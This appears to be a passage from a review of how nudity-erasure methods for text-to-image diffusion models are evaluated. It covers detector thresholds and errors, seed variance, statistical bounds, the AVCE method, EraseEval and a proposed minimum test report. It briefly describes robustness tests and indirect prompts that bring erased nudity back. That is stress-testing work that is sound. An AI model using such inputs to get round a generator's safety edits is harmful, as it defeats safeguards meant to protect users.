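Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images per prompt and counted only exposed genitals as nudity. Gandikota and colleagues generated one image per prompt, using the prompt's stored seed (the number that determines the starting noise), and reported nine classes of exposed body parts.

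NudeNet gives each body part it finds a confidence score between 0 and 1. Researchers choose a threshold and decide which parts count as nudity. Suppose it gives a swimmer's bare belly a score of 0.5 (an invented number). *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts any exposed part above 0.45, so the swimmer would count as nude. *Beyond Text Prompts* also counts bellies, but only above 0.6, so the swimmer would not. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) would not count the belly at any score, because its list contains only intimate parts. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses two versions of NudeNet with different lists, to match the earlier work it compares itself with.

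The choice of body parts can decide which method looks best. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, ran NudeNet at a threshold of 0.6 on images that SDXL generated for the I2P prompts. The table regroups their counts, and AVCE is their own method:

| Method | All detections | Armpits, bellies and feet | Women's breasts, buttocks and genitals | Genitals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
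| Unedited | 694 | 428 | 238 | 15 |
| MACE | 491 | 316 | 166 | 6 |
| UCE | 354 | 228 | 121 | 1 |
| ESD | 317 | 219 | 93 | 1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 236 | 163 | 71 | 1 |
| AVCE | 77 | 48 | 29 | 1 |

AVCE leaves a third as many detections as AdvUnlearn when all detections are counted, but the last four methods tie when only genitals are counted, as in the original I2P tests.

### When the judge is wrong

NudeNet often flags pictures without nudity. In the *VisualErase* tests, it flagged covered people, censor-style blur, armour and puppets. False alarms also occur with unedited models. On one set of prompts, Farashah and colleagues found that NudeNet flagged 68% of the original FLUX model's images, while LlavaGuard rated 11.5% of them unsafe for sexual content or nudity. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* raises NudeNet's threshold to 0.8 to reduce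 false alarms, but a higher threshold also misses more real nudity.

Some researchers now use vision-language models to evaluate the images. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) uses one alongside NudeNet. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses one as its main measure and keeps NudeNet for comparison with older work. These models take in the whole scene, so bare feet or a suit of armour should cause fewer errors.

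LlavaGuard classifies whether a picture is safe, which is not quite the same as whether it shows nudity. If it rates a photograph of a life model as safe, the picture counts as a successful removal, even if the specification requires removing all photographic nudes. It also assigns only one category to each picture, so it could label a violent picture containing nudity as violence, and the nudity count would miss it.

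Vision-language models can also describe things that are not in the picture, so *Erasing with Precision* counts a concept as present only if a separate detector confirms it. Some commercial models refuse to describe certain images.

### The same prompt with different noise

A prompt that gives a clothed person with one seed may give a nude with another. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) measured this with 200 prompts for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated one image per prompt with a fixed seed, then 20 more with different seeds. They classified the results with Open-NSFW2, which scores the whole picture.

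For ESD, 28 of 200 images (14%) from the fixed seed contained nudity, compared with 510 of 4,000 (12.75%) from the 20 seeds. The single seed therefore estimated the average rate well, but it did not reliably show which prompts could produce nudity. Among prompts that produced no nudity with the fixed seed, 7% of the images from other seeds contained it, compared with 22% for MACE and 25% for UCE.

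If every prompt that passed with ESD had the same 7% chance of producing nudity in each image, 77% of them would do so at least once in 20 attempts. The real share is probably lower, because some prompts are riskier than others. The prompts that failed with the fixed seed seem to have produced nudity in about half of their other images.

Komaei Koma and colleagues also propose adaptive sampling, a remedy for methods that train step by step. At each step, the model generates images from 20 starting noises, and NudeNet scores them for nudity. The model then trains on the four noises whose images scored highest.

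To check the detectors, five students labelled 2,000 images per method, generated from 100 prompts with 20 seeds each. The table compares their results with the detectors' rates on all 200 prompts. EAP is the method from *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*.

| Images with nudity, % | People | Open-NSFW2 | NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90.0 | 85.2 | 67.5 |
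| UCE | 49.7 | 33.5 | 17.2 |
| EAP | 37.0 | 28.6 | 9.9 |
| Receler | 33.0 | 17.3 | 6.3 |
| ESD | 24.0 | 12.8 | 5.3 |
| Receler, adaptive sampling | 21.8 | 8.2 | 2.6 |
| EAP, adaptive sampling | 18.6 | 16.0 | 6.9 |
| ESD, adaptive sampling | 2.8 | 5.0 | 2.3 |

Komaei Koma and colleagues write that the human judgements closely match the automatic ones, but the match is in the ranking rather than the rates. People found nudity in ESD's images nearly twice as often as Open-NSFW2 did, and more than four times as often as NudeNet. The different prompt sets probably explain only a small part of the gap, because people and Open-NSFW2 gave similar rates for the unedited model.

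NudeNet therefore missed a lot of nudity here, but it raised many false alarms in the VisualErase and FLUX tests, so no single correction factor would fix its counts. Human and detector counts can also rank erasure methods differently. With adaptive sampling, people found less nudity after EAP than after Receler, but both detectors found more after EAP.

The human labels have their own weakness, since the published results don't show how often the five annotators agreed.

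### What a clean result allows

Finding no nudity in a test doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If a model produces nudity at a rate $p$, the chance that $n$ independent images all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. VisualErase's clean result on 118 cases is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.5% (3/118). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean images.

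This bound assumes that the judge detects every nude. If VisualErase's judge detects only 15 in 19, as it did on the labelled pictures, the bound rises to about 3.2%.

Generating more images from the same prompts with different seeds gives a better estimate for those prompts, but finding out about other prompts requires testing more of them. Suppose that 2% of all possible prompts always produce nudity and the rest never do. A test with 100 random prompts has a 13% chance of including none of that 2%, however many seeds it uses. The results also apply only to prompts like those tested, so a clean result on short English prompts is weak evidence about long prompts or prompts in Hindi.

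### What robustness tests add

Robustness tests use inputs chosen because they tend to bring the concept back, so a high rate is stronger evidence that the concept remains than a low rate is that it is gone. Deng and colleagues ran three such tests for nudity on SDXL. The unedited model produced nudity in 97% to 98% of cases. The rate was 81% to 89% after erasure with ESD, 65% to 77% with STEREO, and 12% to 15% with AVCE. STEREO did far better in the VisualErase tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where its highest rate with text inputs was 1.1%. A robustness result on one generator therefore can't be assumed to hold on another.

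A result from one test can't be assumed to hold on another. For ESD, adaptive sampling lowered the rate from 76% to 23% on one test, but only from 46% to 36% on another.

### Building the audit into the edit

Deng and colleagues designed AVCE, an auditing-aware method that tries to remove a concept from both the layers that handle words and those that handle the picture. They point out that many edits change only the key and value weights in cross-attention, which make up 2.2% of the U-Net's parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13% in SDXL.

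The method first searches for embeddings that still produce the target and combines them into a single point. It then edits cross-attention with a formula similar to UCE's, so that this point gives roughly the output of an empty prompt. It also edits self-attention. For a single target, let $v$ be the average activation in the regions where the target is forming. Each key or value matrix $W$ becomes

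$$W'=W\,(I+\kappa\,vv^{T})^{-1}.$$

If $v$ has length 1 and $\kappa$ is 1, the edit halves the part of every input that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. It also weakens any other concept that shares this direction.

A short training phase corrects what the formulas leave behind. It trains self-attention with the original cross-attention weights in place, teaching the model to respond to "nudity" as it does to an empty prompt. Self-attention therefore has to suppress the concept without help from the edited cross-attention weights. A keep set of 50 prompts about everyday objects and scenes protects other content.

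Deng and colleagues then run an audit that uses no text. After AVCE, a classifier's average confidence that the results showed the removed content was 0.21, compared with 0.65 to 0.87 for the older methods. The paper gives no figure for the unedited model, so it is unclear how much the older methods achieved. A second score measures how similar the results are to a reference picture of the target. The paper treats high similarity as a sign of removal, which seems backwards, so the confidence score is easier to trust.

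The paper calls this erasure "verifiable", which is too strong. AVCE passed one kind of audit, which its developers had in mind when they designed the method. They acknowledge that other audits might find traces of the concept, and that they did not test whether further training would bring it back. The nudity tests also did not measure whether the erasure damaged the generator's ability to produce swimwear, medical images or people in general.

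### Four scores in one

*Erasing with Precision* checks the other side of the claim, that only the target has gone. Its evaluation, EraseEval, gives an edited model four scores between 0 and 1:

- $M_1$ uses prompts that name the target. A vision-language model describes the images from the original and edited models, and the score measures how similar the descriptions are.
- $M_2$ uses indirect prompts, which never name the target but made the original model draw it. The score measures how similar the images from the two models are.
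- $M_3$ measures how much of the original CLIP score remains on everyday captions.
- $M_4$ measures how well image quality survives on the same captions, using a distance similar to FID.

The first two scores count an image as zero if the target still appears in it. The total is the geometric mean

$$M=\sqrt[4]{M_1M_2M_3M_4},$$

so a zero on any score makes the total zero.

The tests covered 11 methods and 18 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For Van Gogh, every method scored above 0.93 on prompts that named him, but seven of them scored zero on indirect prompts. Testing only with the target's name would not have revealed this gap.

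The scores for everyday captions were similar across methods, except for SDD, which did very badly. After SDD erased objects, its CLIP score was about a third of the original, yet it still scored 0.94 on $M_1$. Similar descriptions are therefore weak evidence that the rest of the prompt has survived.

None of the 18 concepts was nudity, but indirect prompts can produce that too. *Erasing with Precision* cites an earlier finding that the prompt "model, an oil painting" produces a nude about 13% of the time. At that rate, a test that generates one image would miss the problem 87% of the time, while a test with 20 seeds would catch it at least once 94% of the time.

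### A minimum test report

A developer who claims to have removed nudity should publish at least the following:

1. A written definition that settles the borderline cases, together with the detector's version, its threshold and the body parts it counts.
2. Separate results for ordinary prompts that name the target and indirect prompts that don't. With 300 prompts of each kind and no failures, the upper bound on the share of prompts that fail under the test is about 1% for each kind.
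3. Several seeds per prompt, perhaps 20, with both the share of images that show nudity and the share of prompts that produce it at least once.
4. A human check of a random sample. It should include images that the detector passed, because missed nudity can only be found there, and report how often the judges agreed.
5. Results from before and after the edit for close neighbours, such as swimwear, breastfeeding, life drawing, medical images and ordinary portraits. EraseBench offers a model for choosing them.
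6. Results for unrelated content, based on finished images. Feature scores from inside the model can add to these but not replace them.
7. Results for the generator that the developer will actually release, because success on Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not carry over to newer designs.

A claim that the model has lost the ability to draw nudity also needs robustness tests and a test without text.

The prompts in this list would require 12,000 images. At 3.55 seconds each, the speed Cassano and colleagues measured for Stable Diffusion without steering, one GPU could generate them in about 12 hours. Larger models take longer, but the evidence is also weakest for them. When Komaei Koma and colleagues tested FLUX with 20 seeds per prompt, EraseAnything lowered the share of images with nudity only from 39% to 25%.
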